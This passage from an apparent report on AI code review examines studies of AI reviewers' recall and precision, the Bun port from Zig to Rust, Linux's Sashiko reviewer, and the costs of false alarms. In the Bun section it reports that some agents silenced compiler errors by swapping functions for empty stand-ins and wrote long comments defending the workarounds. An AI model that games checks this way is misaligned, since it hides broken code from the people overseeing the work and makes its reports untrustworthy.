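| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent | 39.9% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 13.8% |

A single model given the diff found up to half of the listed problems but buried them among many other comments. Claude as an agent posted about one-twentieth as many comments, and they were correct much more often, but it missed more than four-fifths of the problems. The agent figures are rough, since Zhang and colleagues give Claude's overall recall as an agent as 10.1%, which is lower than all three of its figures by group and so cannot be their average. GPT-5.2 may have done badly as an agent partly because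 it ran through another company's tool.

The expanded key is still incomplete. Some comments counted as wrong were probably correct observations that nobody had listed, so true precision is likely higher than the table shows. True recall is probably lower. All five models tested also helped generate the key, so it favours problems that such models can find, and it omits any defect that every person and model overlooked.

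These models date from late 2025. Newer models also missed a large share of the known problems (Claude Opus 4.6 in Song's test and Claude Opus 5.5 in Shen and colleagues' test), but the three tests differ too much to show a trend.

### What people and AI reviewers comment on

Human reviewers comment on a wider range of things than AI reviewers, which write almost entirely about defects and improvements. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, about half of the human reviewers' comments were suggestions for improving the code. Questions about the change made up 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code, and another 4–6% passed on knowledge about the project. When reviewing human-written code, AI reviewers named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything in 87.7% of their comments, while human reviewers did so in 31.3%.

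The products differ in what they comment on. In the same data, 99% of Cursor's comments concerned defects, compared with 20% of Claude Code's, though Claude Code's comments predate the review system that Anthropic introduced in March 2026. Cynthia and colleagues similarly found that about 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned missing or incorrect functions, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which were more often about alternative solutions or documentation. A team that found that one AI reviewer mostly commented on style might get very different comments from another.

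Lin and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of how developers responded to each kind of comment. Three-quarters of the CodeRabbit comments in their data concerned what the code does, and the rest concerned how easy it is to maintain. In the table, "invalid" means the developer considered the comment mistaken, redundant or out of scope. "Unwanted" means the comment was technically valid but the developer preferred the code as it was. The remaining comments led to a discussion.

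| Subject of the comment | Comments | Accepted | Rejected as invalid | Rejected as unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (comparisons, control flow, calculations) | 2,351 | 40.4% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| Missing or incorrect function | 13,457 | 36.2% | 35.8% | 20.7% |
| Checking and cleaning input values | 5,496 | 36.4% | 33.8% | 23.8% |
| Interaction with libraries, databases and other parts | 1,230 | 33.6% | 40.8% | 17.0% |
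| Choice of solution | 3,619 | 32.0% | 24.6% | 34.7% |
| Organisation of the code | 2,383 | 38.7% | 23.5% | 30.7% |

### Errors in the changed lines

Comments on logic did slightly better than comments on most other subjects. AACR-Bench gives similar evidence, since models given the diff found more of the problems visible in it. Ana's `<=` looks like this type of error, but recognising it as an error requires a fact from the billing code.

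In its best-known catch, Anthropic's AI reviewer flagged a one-line change to a production service as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step in which the service checks who is making a request. The change looked routine, and colleagues usually approve such changes at a glance. The Anthropic engineer who wrote it fixed the line before merging and said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

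For example, suppose a service reads each caller's password from a field called `token`, and a developer changes one line to rename the field `auth_token` under a new naming rule. The new name is clear and the diff looks like routine cleanup, but the programs that call the service still send `token`, so the service finds no password and rejects every caller. A reviewer who searches for the old name will find the mismatch, and the author can then confirm it in a minute. AI reviewers are especially valuable for defects like this, which are hard to notice but easy to check.

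A model can misread code even when that code is part of the change under review. Lin and colleagues traced the causes of 7,570 false alarms and found that CodeRabbit had misunderstood the code it was reviewing in 43.4% of them. In one case, it warned that a function used two names the file had never imported. The developer replied that the function had been removed, so nothing needed those names.

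### Security faults and faults that cross files

The evidence on security is thin. The three field studies that sort comments by subject have no separate category for it, and their figures don't show what share of security holes an AI reviewer finds. The closest category is the checking and cleaning of input values, where failures can let an attacker in. Developers accepted 36.4% of CodeRabbit's comments on this, about the same as for its comments overall, but the category also includes harmless slips such as failing to handle an empty field. One false alarm in the same study was a security warning about storing a user's identifier during login, which the developer rejected because a later step needed the identifier.

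Faults that cross files are better documented. Developers rejected 40.8% of CodeRabbit's comments on interactions with other components as invalid, the highest share for any common subject. In one false alarm, CodeRabbit reported that new connection types had no validation code, but the code was in a different file. In AACR-Bench, models that saw only the diff found a smaller share of the problems that needed more context. The drop was steep for Qwen3-Coder and gentle for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 still found 43% of the problems that supposedly required other files, without seeing any of those files. Some of these finds were probably lucky guesses, since it posted more than two comments per block of changed code, and the engineers may have overestimated how much context a few of the problems needed.

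Extra context helps AI reviewers only if it is relevant to the change. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude three pieces of code chosen for their similarity to the change, its recall stayed at 42.9% and its precision fell slightly. Code that resembles a change often has nothing to do with whether the change works. At Kuaishou, Lu and colleagues found more key bugs when they supplied the code connected to the variables in the change. When Claude worked as an agent, it chose its own context. Unlike the models given only the diff, it did better on problems that required more than the changed lines than on problems that didn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents focus on distant files and overlook obvious faults in the changed lines. Agents may also post only the problems they have been able to confirm.

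### Missed reuse and design

If a developer writes a new date-formatting function when the codebase already has one, other developers must keep the two consistent. The duplicate works, so no test fails, and the diff doesn't show that the original exists. None of the field studies measured how often AI reviewers notice this kind of duplication.

Indirect signs suggest that AI reviewers don't often notice when new code duplicates existing code. Human reviewers point authors to existing code, as when one told an author to look at a particular configuration file for an example. Authors adopted 75.8% of the suggestions that Zhong and colleagues classed as sharing this sort of knowledge, a higher rate than for any other type, but AI reviewers made too few of them to compare. The AI suggestions that authors adopted also added more code than the human ones, an average of 0.24 lines per suggestion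 against 0.09. They made the code slightly more complex, while human suggestions made it slightly simpler. Replacing a duplicate with a call to an existing function would usually shorten the code. But these are small averages over many kinds of edit, and suggestions from one product, Greptile, reduced complexity.

AI reviewers often make reasonable design suggestions that developers don't want. Developers accepted only 32% of CodeRabbit's comments on the choice of solution, even though these were invalid less often than its comments on defects. One developer turned down a proposal to add error handling because the code was a prototype. In the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the most common reason for leaving a comment unresolved was that the design was deliberate (112 of 470). Core developers, the most active fifth of each project's contributors, wrote 81 of these 112 replies,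 and they are the most likely to know why the code is the way it is.

Both studies rely on the developer's own account, and a design that a developer truthfully calls deliberate may still be weak. The rejection rates therefore show that AI reviewers often don't know the reasons for a decision, but are weaker evidence of whether the decision was good.

### Whether the change should exist

AI reviewers generally accept the purpose of a change and look for faults in how the author carried it out. They rarely ask questions like this one, from a human reviewer in Zhong and colleagues' data: "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" The removal might have been a mistake, in which case improving the code would not help.

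AI reviewers often lack information about the wider project. Lin and colleagues classed 1,763 of the rejected CodeRabbit comments as out of scope, and traced about half of these to a failure to account for the project's plans, such as other open pull requests and existing tickets. Of the false alarms, 43% involved a misunderstanding of how the whole system was meant to work. For example, when one change made a web page load more questions automatically, CodeRabbit flagged an endless loop of requests as a critical fault. The changed code alone did not show whether the requests would stop, but the developer explained that the server determines whether another page exists and signals the web page when to stop.

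The same lack of knowledge can lead a reviewer to approve a change it should have stopped. For example, an interviewee told Newman and colleagues that the team merged the mail-program change before noticing the damage. The interviewee described this as a failure by the team, so it is not a measured miss by a particular AI reviewer. Developers at Microsoft have also reported issues that AI reviewers missed.

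Shen and colleagues measured such misses, but for more than half of their wrong changes to Django, the original request may not have required the behaviour at issue. An AI reviewer cannot enforce a requirement it hasn't been given. Human reviewers have the same limitation, but they can ask the author when they are unsure what a change is for.

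## AI review of large changes

Ben could keep all of Ana's change in his head while he checked it. Nobody can do that with a change of several thousand lines, which a coding agent can write in minutes. An AI reviewer can read a change that large without getting tired, but it still has to work out how the parts fit together.

### Why size makes review harder

To judge a large change, a reviewer needs to know what the old code did, why the author is changing it and what else depends on it. By the fortieth file, she may have forgotten a detail from the third. Addy Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that review used to keep pace with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than the senior engineer needs to read a paragraph.

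The number of possible interactions grows faster than the change does. Five changed files form 10 pairs that might conflict, and fifty files form 1,225. A change can also conflict with code outside it. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that let programs use cryptographic hashes in a new part of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Hashes need no key, so the author reasonably left out the function that sets one. But an older function in the kernel assumed it was there and called it whenever a program supplied a key, so a program that selected a hash and supplied a key could crash the system.

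A model shares the first two difficulties, context and interactions. It usually starts a review with no memory of the codebase. It reads quickly, but its input has a maximum length and extra material can distract it, as Lu and colleagues suspected at Kuaishou. It does not tire, and a company can assign more agents to a larger change, as Anthropic does. But if each agent reads one part, some agent still has to check the parts against each other.

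The number of lines changed is only a rough guide to how hard a change is to review. In November 2026, a test release of Linux changed thousands of files, mostly because a script had made one- or two-line edits in each. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that Torvalds, who leads the project, called the release very straightforward. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* reports that the remaining changes looked ordinary once the scripted edits were hidden. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the number of comments and the time to merge from what is known when a pull request opens, including its size. They found that their models explained only a modest part of either, and suggest that reviewers' availability and each team's habits play a major role.

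### Findings per thousand lines

Anthropic has published figures for its own AI reviewer by size of change. The last column below is a calculation from them.

| Lines changed | Pull requests with findings | Average findings | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 84% | 7.5 | At most 7.5 |
| Under 50 | 31% | 0.5 | At least 10 |

Every large pull request changed more than 1,000 lines, so an average of 7.5 findings means at most 7.5 per thousand lines. Every small one changed fewer than 50, so half a finding each means at least 10 per thousand. The real gap is probably wider. If the large changes averaged 2,000 lines and the small ones 25, the densities would be 3.75 and 20. (The average of 0.5 must include pull requests without findings, since any other has at least one. The calculation assumes that the 7.5 does too.)

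A large change is therefore more likely to receive a finding but receives fewer per line. Either large changes contain fewer defects per line, or the reviewer misses a larger share of them. Suppose, ignoring false alarms, that the reviewer finds 60% of the defects in small changes. Ten findings per thousand lines would then mean about 16.7 defects. If large changes have the same defect density, 7.5 findings per thousand lines mean that the reviewer finds only 45% of their defects. If large changes have only 12.5 defects per thousand lines, the reviewer still finds 60%. Anthropic's figures fit both cases equally well.

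Large changes probably produce fewer findings per line both because they contain fewer defects per line and because the system misses more of them. They often include generated code, moved files and repeated edits, which may have few defects per line, but they also have more interactions for the system to miss. The system removes duplicates, so one mistake repeated in thirty files might produce a single finding. Some findings concern bugs that were already in the codebase, which do not belong in a count of defects per changed line. Planting the same defects in small and large changes would show whether the system misses more in large ones, but Anthropic's announcement reports no such test.

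### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner merged a pull request that added more than a million lines to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He had used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computation at list prices. To read a million new lines in that time, he would have had to read 63 a minute, day and night. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains what he did instead of reading every line. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

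Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the resulting rules into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust checks and Zig leaves to the programmer, and two reviewing agents checked their proposals. After a trial on three files, he ran the full process on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for places where it departed from the original or the rules, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate conversations from the translator, and their only job was to find faults.

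After two AI reviewers had examined every line, no part of the program worked yet. Sumner had barred the agents from running the compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can execute, because it was too slow to run for every file. When he later sorted out the dependencies among the program's roughly 100 parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Agents fixed these one part at a time, again with two reviewers for each set of fixes.

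Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. He generally dealt with mistakes by changing the instructions that had produced them rather than correcting the code by hand.

The strongest check was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions, and it made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on every system and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. For his own review, he checked that the AI reviewers caught discrepancies and enforced the rules, and he read a lot of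 the old and new code side by side. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside reading of the project's history, counted 276 merges from the agents' branches and found that the method for checking that the code compiled changed twice as the port grew.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, while Rust's `debug_assert!` removes that code from release builds. One such line looked like a faithful translation, but it also registered a file for live reloading, so reloading worked in debug builds and broke in release builds.

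Another regression was easier to see. An agent had set a storage size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment marking it as a stand-in until a later phase. The code passed two reviewers per file, a million checks and Sumner's own reading, and was merged with the value unchanged. The smaller size cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit.

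Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change of this size, but it includes only those people had noticed within eight weeks of the merge. The port had real use in that time, because Claude Code had run on it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixes. The regression and bug-fix counts both come from Sumner, who ran the project, and neither measures how many defects remain.

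### Patch review for the Linux kernel

Linux has a longer public record of AI review, covering thousands of changes. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to mailing lists, often as a numbered series. *Learning From Developers* (2026) found that 53.2% of the patches it examined had no review and that maintainers, the people responsible for each part of the kernel, had answered only 23.2%.

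Since March 2026, an AI reviewer called Sashiko has read every patch sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list and several other lists. Google engineers built it, and the Linux Foundation now owns it. The project page compares Sashiko to a team of specialists covering areas such as overall design, security, memory and resource management, and faults that arise when several tasks run at once.

In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Roman Gushchin (2026) tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs that human reviewers had missed. Linux bug fixes often name the patch that introduced the bug, so he could check whether Sashiko would have flagged that patch. It found 53% of the bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier.

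This is much better evidence than an action rate, because the defects are real and Gushchin knew how many there were. But he built Sashiko himself, and the test cannot be used to compare it with human reviewers. The test includes only bugs that people missed, so people score zero by design. It also excludes any bug that a person would have caught but Sashiko would have missed. Gushchin adds that some of the bugs, such as performance problems, are very hard or impossible to find by reading code.

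Estimates of false alarms vary widely. Gushchin wrote that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes reported trivial issues. ETN's *Tekoäly tarkistaa nyt Linux-ytimen koodia*, a Finnish trade report, gives the developers' preliminary estimate of the false alarm rate as under 20%, with debatable cases making up much of that. Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains part of the kernel's memory management, wrote in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026), his reply to the announcement, that Sashiko had got quite a bit wrong and was noisier than an earlier set of review instructions run through Claude. He didn't want it to email his contributors yet, but he was already checking its website and was about to fix bugs it had found in his own patches.

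His colleague Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a required step and put its hit rate at about 60%. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, records Stoakes's objection that this is a rate per review, not per comment. The same analysis extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, or 2.3 per review. If 60% of those reviews had one correct comment each and the rest had none, about 26% of all comments would be correct. If every comment in that 60% was correct, the figure would be around 60%. Both figures are lower than the developers' estimate of under 20% false alarms implies, perhaps because the developers didn't count true but trivial comments as false. Wu and colleagues cite another evaluation, in which 16 of 48 reviews were incorrect.

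The Microsoft employee also used a program to sort the findings by the phrases they contained. About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% concerned how it interacted with existing code and 9% concerned older bugs nearby. Comments on interactions were the longest, averaging 103 words, because they also had to explain the old code. In the 19% of reviews that mentioned older bugs, those bugs took up over a quarter of the text on average. A developer who receives such a review may feel obliged to respond to comments about someone else's mistakes.

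Wu and colleagues report that maintainers answered only 21.2% of Sashiko's emails and confirmed the reported bug in 9.3% of cases. The researchers' system, ReproCue, tries to write a program that triggers the bug. It succeeded for 49 of 100 recent reviews, and maintainers confirmed 69.4% of the reports that came with such a program. This comparison favors ReproCue, because false alarms rarely yield a working program and so are mostly excluded from its confirmation rate. Having a working program still saves people work. In one case, the discussion took about 50 hours to get from the written review to the maintainers' agreement, while ReproCue produced a working program in about one hour.

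### Small changes in large codebases

The hash patch was a problem because of code it did not change. Surrounding code can therefore make even a small change difficult to review, and splitting the change won't help. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measures how often reviewers refer to this code. For example, one reviewer of a documentation change said that a different function, in a file the change did not touch, was the more common choice.

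Farrag used a program to look for such references in 92,042 comments that people had left on coding agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, and found them in 6.5% of the comments. The odds of a reference rose by a factor of 1.35 with each tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). One such increase would raise the share from 6.5% to about 8.6%. A larger codebase contains more names that a comment could match by chance, but Farrag estimated the rate of chance matches at each size and found that they did not explain the rise.

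Most of the increase seems to occur between small repositories, with fewer than about 300 code files, and medium ones, with up to about 3,000. The estimates for larger repositories are imprecise. Human pull requests in 1,845 of the same repositories showed a similar pattern, so the study provides little evidence that large codebases are especially difficult for agents. But developers often open agents' pull requests from their own accounts and may have already supplied the missing knowledge. The 6.5% is probably too low because the program misses many references. Larger projects may also review pull requests differently.

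An AI reviewer can search a large codebase for a function much faster than a person, but it may still fail to identify which rule the function is supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 past bugs from four established projects, including the database program SQLite. In each bug, the code broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs when given only the source code, and 20 when the researchers also stated the broken rule.

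Stating the rule greatly narrows the search, so the second result doesn't predict how well the model would do in ordinary review. It does suggest that the model could usually follow the code once it knew what to check. Some of the bugs may also have been in the models' training data. Without seeing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least 8 of the 10 bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

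A reviewer that explores a large codebase will also keep finding old problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Catching an old bug like the one in TrueNAS is useful, but waiting for the reviewer to run out of old bugs may take a long time. A team can record them separately and let the change go ahead.

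### Ways of dividing a large change

The usual remedy is to split a large change into several pull requests. Each needs less context, and if one causes trouble, the team can undo it without undoing the others. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that agents' pull requests on narrow, well-defined tasks were generally merged at higher rates than those that needed wide context, though a merge does not prove that the code was correct. Putting mechanical edits in their own pull request also helps, because a reviewer can check the script that made them and a few of the results, then give the handwritten code her full attention.

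Splitting a large change into smaller pull requests can hide faults that appear only when the pieces are combined. Suppose a website checks a customer's permission on both the page and the server. One pull request removes the page check because the server repeats it, and another removes the server check because the page has already done it. Either is safe alone, so a reviewer who sees only one has good reason to approve it, but after both merge, nothing checks permission. Splitting can also hide the purpose of the work, because a reviewer may approve a series of sensible steps towards a design that she would have rejected as a whole.

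Anthropic's Claude Code team guards against bad combinations with a merge queue, which reruns all automated checks on the latest main codebase with the new change included. *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, summarises the team's description of its process. The queue would catch the missing permission check only if a test tried to enter without permission. Without such a test, someone has to review the combined change.

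Some work is also awkward to deliver in pieces. Sumner ported Bun all at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages, and that code tends to stay. He divided the review by file instead, and relied on the compiler and the tests to check the whole port.

Layered review checks a large change in several ways without splitting it up. On the Claude Code team, one agent first runs the tests and another reviews the diff in a fresh conversation. Further automated checks follow, then the multi-agent reviewer and a separate security review. The number of people who must approve the change depends on its risk, and new features usually reach employees before customers. @IT reports that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team had to undo fell by over 40%. These figures come from the company itself and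 exclude unnoticed errors. Several layers use Claude, so they may miss the same defects.

An AI-written walkthrough helps a human reader by explaining a change and suggesting a reading order. It may also repeat the author's mistake in clearer language, especially if the same model wrote the code and the walkthrough. The long explanatory comments in the Bun port also justified code that was wrong.

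Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable* reports that when Torvalds received a fix to kernel code that he found too obscure to follow, he used AI tools to break up the large functions, which made the code easier to read. He then ran it in a test program, which confirmed the reported bug and exposed three more, all dating from 2013.

When a change isn't meant to alter a program's behaviour, reviewers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This works well for a port or a reorganisation because the old program's results serve as the correct answers, and the amount of reading no longer grows with each line. An AI reviewer could also search for inputs that produce different results in the two versions. Anthropic's researchers scored their bug test similarly, counting a bug as found when an input produced different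 results before and after the official fix.

A new feature has no old version to compare with, so this method can show only that the rest of the program still works. Even for a port, it covers only the inputs and program version that somebody tests. The live-reloading bug, for example, appeared only in released versions of Bun. The comparison also treats the old program's mistakes as correct. The agents copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and it became apparent only when the undersized storage blocks made Bun crash.

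## The cost of a review: fees, false alarms and time spent checking

Suppose Ana's team turns on an AI reviewer for all its pull requests. The company pays a fee for each review, and Ana may have to wait for the result. She then has to check every finding, which takes time even when the finding is correct. If a finding is wrong, she may change code that worked, and after a few wrong or trivial findings she may stop reading them carefully. The bill includes only the fee, which can be much smaller than the cost of the time spent checking.

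### Fees and waiting times

When Anthropic launched its multi-agent reviewer in March 2026, it said the average review cost $15 to $25 and took around 20 minutes. The product's documentation, *Code Review*, gave the same figures in late October. The fee rises with the size of the pull request, the complexity of the codebase and the number of possible problems the system has to verify.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, sells a lighter reviewer called Bugbot. It used to cost $40 a month per developer, but Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) announced a switch to charging per review, at an average of $1.00 to $1.50. In June, Cursor's *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* reported that the average review time had fallen from about five minutes to about 90 seconds. A longer post with the same title, by Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026), adds that 90% of reviews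 finish in under three minutes. In August, Cursor's *Bugbot usage-based billing* still listed $1.00 to $1.50, so it is unclear whether that range includes June's 22% price cut. If it doesn't, the average is now $0.78 to $1.17.

For a team that opens 40 pull requests a day, the listed prices give these bills:

| | Anthropic Code Review | Cursor Bugbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per review | $15–25 | $1.00–1.50 |
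| Average wait | About 20 minutes | About 90 seconds |
| Daily bill, one review per pull request | $600–1,000 | $40–60 |
| Daily bill, three reviews per pull request | $1,800–3,000 | $120–180 |

The last row matters because both products can review a pull request again each time its author uploads a new version. Teams can set Anthropic's reviewer to run once, when the pull request opens, or only on request. Most changes may not need repeated reviews. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith report that 23% of pull requests in one repository of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, went through more than one round with the project's own review bot.

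A 20-minute wait makes little difference if a colleague will take hours to review the change. It matters more if Ana has to fix something and wait for another review, since three rounds would take an hour with Anthropic's reviewer and under five minutes with Bugbot. Both companies let developers run a review before they submit the change. At OpenHands, the mean time to merge fell by 58% after the team added the bot, so an automated step doesn't have to slow a team down. But Wang and Smith are describing their own product, and the repository more than doubled in size over the same period, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

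The prices of some AI review tools can't be compared. Since June 2026, GitHub has charged for Copilot reviews by the amount of AI computation they use and, in private repositories, for server time (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, the company chooses the model automatically and does not disclose which one it used, so customers can't estimate the cost from its price list. Codacy's *AI Code Review Cost Simulator* (2026) therefore gives no total for Copilot. Codacy, which sells a competing product, also warns that three of the five vendors it compared changed how they bill between April and June.

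A lower fee may not mean better value. Cursor reports that Bugbot finds an average of 0.62 bugs per review, which works out at $1.61 to $2.42 per reported bug. Anthropic's cost per finding can't be calculated because it publishes its number of findings by size of change but its price only as an overall average. Codacy points out that its simulator cannot show whether a $15–25 review finds proportionally more real bugs than a $1.25 one. In Cursor's internal comparison of two Bugbot settings, the high-effort setting found 35% more bugs, and developers still resolved 80% of them before merging. That suggests the extra findings were about as useful as the others, but Cursor gives no price for the high-effort setting.

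### What makes a finding worth posting

By the time an AI reviewer has a possible finding, the company has already paid for the computation. Whether to post the finding depends on the other costs. Trębacz and colleagues give OpenAI's rule for this decision, which in symbols is:

*V* = *p* × *S* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

*V* is the expected value of posting the finding, and *p* is the chance that it is correct. *S* is the cost that a correct finding saves, *c* is the cost of checking the finding, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. The author has to check the finding whether it is right or wrong, so *F* covers only the additional harm of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary edit or lost trust. Including *c* in *F* would count the checking twice.

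A finding breaks even when *V* is zero. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p* × (*S* + *F*) = *c* + *F*, so the break-even precision is:

*p* = (*c* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose a finding takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 15. If catching the bug saves 120 minutes, the break-even precision is 25/135, or about 19%. If it saves only 12 minutes, the break-even precision rises to 25/27, or about 93%. The table also shows what happens if a clearer comment halves the checking time.

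| Time saved by a correct finding | Break-even with 10 minutes of checking | Break-even with 5 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 19% | 15% |
| 12 minutes | 93% | 74% |

Clearer comments therefore change which bugs are worth reporting. If the reviewer is 80% sure of the 12-minute bug, posting it loses 3.4 minutes on average when checking takes 10 minutes, but gains 1.6 minutes when checking takes 5. Halving the penalty for a false alarm instead would lower the break-even confidence for this bug only to 90%. For minor bugs, making findings easier to check helps more than making false alarms less annoying.

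A correct finding is not worth posting if it saves less time than it takes to check. Trębacz and colleagues give the example that pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook may do more harm than good.

The break-even applies to each finding separately, so a good average can hide findings that weren't worth posting. Suppose an AI reviewer posts ten findings about possible 120-minute bugs, and five are 90% likely to be correct while the other five are only 10% likely. The average precision is 50%, far above the 19% needed, but each of the weak findings still loses 11.5 minutes on average. To leave them out, the AI reviewer needs a realistic estimate of how likely each finding is to be correct.

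Using the same numbers, a team with 40 pull requests a day would get about 25 findings a day from Bugbot, at 0.62 per review. Checking them would take about four hours, which would cost about $410 if an hour of a developer's time costs $100, while the fee would be $40 to $60. At that hourly rate, a $20 review costs as much as 12 minutes of a developer's time. If a finding is 80% likely to be correct and would save 120 minutes, its expected value is 83 minutes, so one such finding in about every seven reviews would cover the fee.

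The time saved is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because it depends on what would have happened without the review. The AI reviewer saved Ana very little if a test would have caught her free-day mistake an hour later, but if the mistake would have reached customers, the reviewer saved the team from having to correct the billing records and perhaps write some awkward emails.

### Why OpenAI puts precision first

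OpenAI accepted what Trębacz and colleagues call modestly reduced recall to make the reviewer's comments more reliable. They argue that people bypass a safeguard that is slow, noisy or cumbersome, even if it is technically good. The value formula leaves out part of this effect because it treats each finding separately, but a false alarm today can make Ana less likely to read a correct finding tomorrow.

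A reviewer that finds fewer bugs can prevent more of them if it raises fewer false alarms, because authors will read more of its comments properly. For example, if a reviewer found 60% of defects but raised so many false alarms that authors read only half of its comments properly, they would learn of 30% of the defects. If another reviewer found only 45% but authors read 90% of its comments properly, they would learn of about 41%.

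Developers may pay less attention to comments they did not ask for. Sun and colleagues found that with the most popular of the older tools they studied, developers addressed 12.8% of valid comments when someone had requested the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically. They suggest that too much automatic feedback makes developers less willing to respond. But people who request a review are probably more willing to act on it anyway, and only 86 of the comments came from requested reviews.

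Developers at Microsoft, however, generally still read AI comments. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of respondents said they had checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid or relevant, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. Only 4% said they mostly ignored them. People may overstate how carefully they check, but these answers suggest that the main problem with unhelpful comments there is the time spent sorting through them.

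OpenAI's reviewer commented on only 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, though developers choose whether to react. Wang and Smith's measure counts every pull request without suggestions as having perfect precision, so a bot that missed a serious bug and posted nothing would still get a perfect score.

### When to accept more false alarms

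A team should put recall first when a missed defect could do serious damage, as in code that handles logins, payments or encryption keys. Suppose finding a security hole saves 100 hours of emergency work. If each finding still takes 10 minutes to check and each false alarm takes another 15, the break-even precision is about 0.4%. The team could check 100 findings, 99 of them wrong, and spend about 41 hours to save 100 hours.

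In practice, people may give up long before that. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne paused another bounty programme in March 2026 because it could not keep up with submissions. These reports came from outsiders hoping for a reward, and a security report can take much longer than 10 minutes to check. If each took five hours, the break-even in the example above would rise from 0.4% to about 5%. Volunteer maintainers also often don't have the hours to spend, which the formula doesn't take into account.

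A stricter reviewer can raise many extra false alarms for each additional mistake it catches. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether programs written for a set of short Python exercises met their requirements. Asking it to explain its judgement as well cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0 but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451, which is about 14 extra false alarms for each additional faulty program caught. Asking for the explanation is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program does more than about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. GPT-4o is an old model and the ratio will differ for newer ones, but a team can do the same calculation for its own reviewer.

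A team can set different reporting thresholds for different parts of its codebase. One of Anthropic's sample instructions limits reports on a folder of scripts to problems that are severe and nearly certain. For its payment code, a team could ask for less severe or less certain problems too. Anthropic also has a `/code-review` command that developers run on their own computers. Its low-effort setting reports only the highest-confidence findings, and higher settings cover more.

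Another option is to search widely for bugs and have software do more of the checking. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested this on warnings from conventional analysers at a company. Its best method separated real problems from false alarms with 93–94% accuracy and took much less time than manual review. The accuracy figure does not show how many real bugs the filter discarded, which is what a security team would most want to know.

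Running the code is often a better check than asking more models for their opinion. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious weakness, even though some had been told to look for reasons to reject the claim. A single test showed that the weakness did not exist. Anthropic offers a deeper review called ultrareview, which reproduces each finding before reporting it. This uses more computation but should leave developers less to check.

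### Noise and abandoned pull requests

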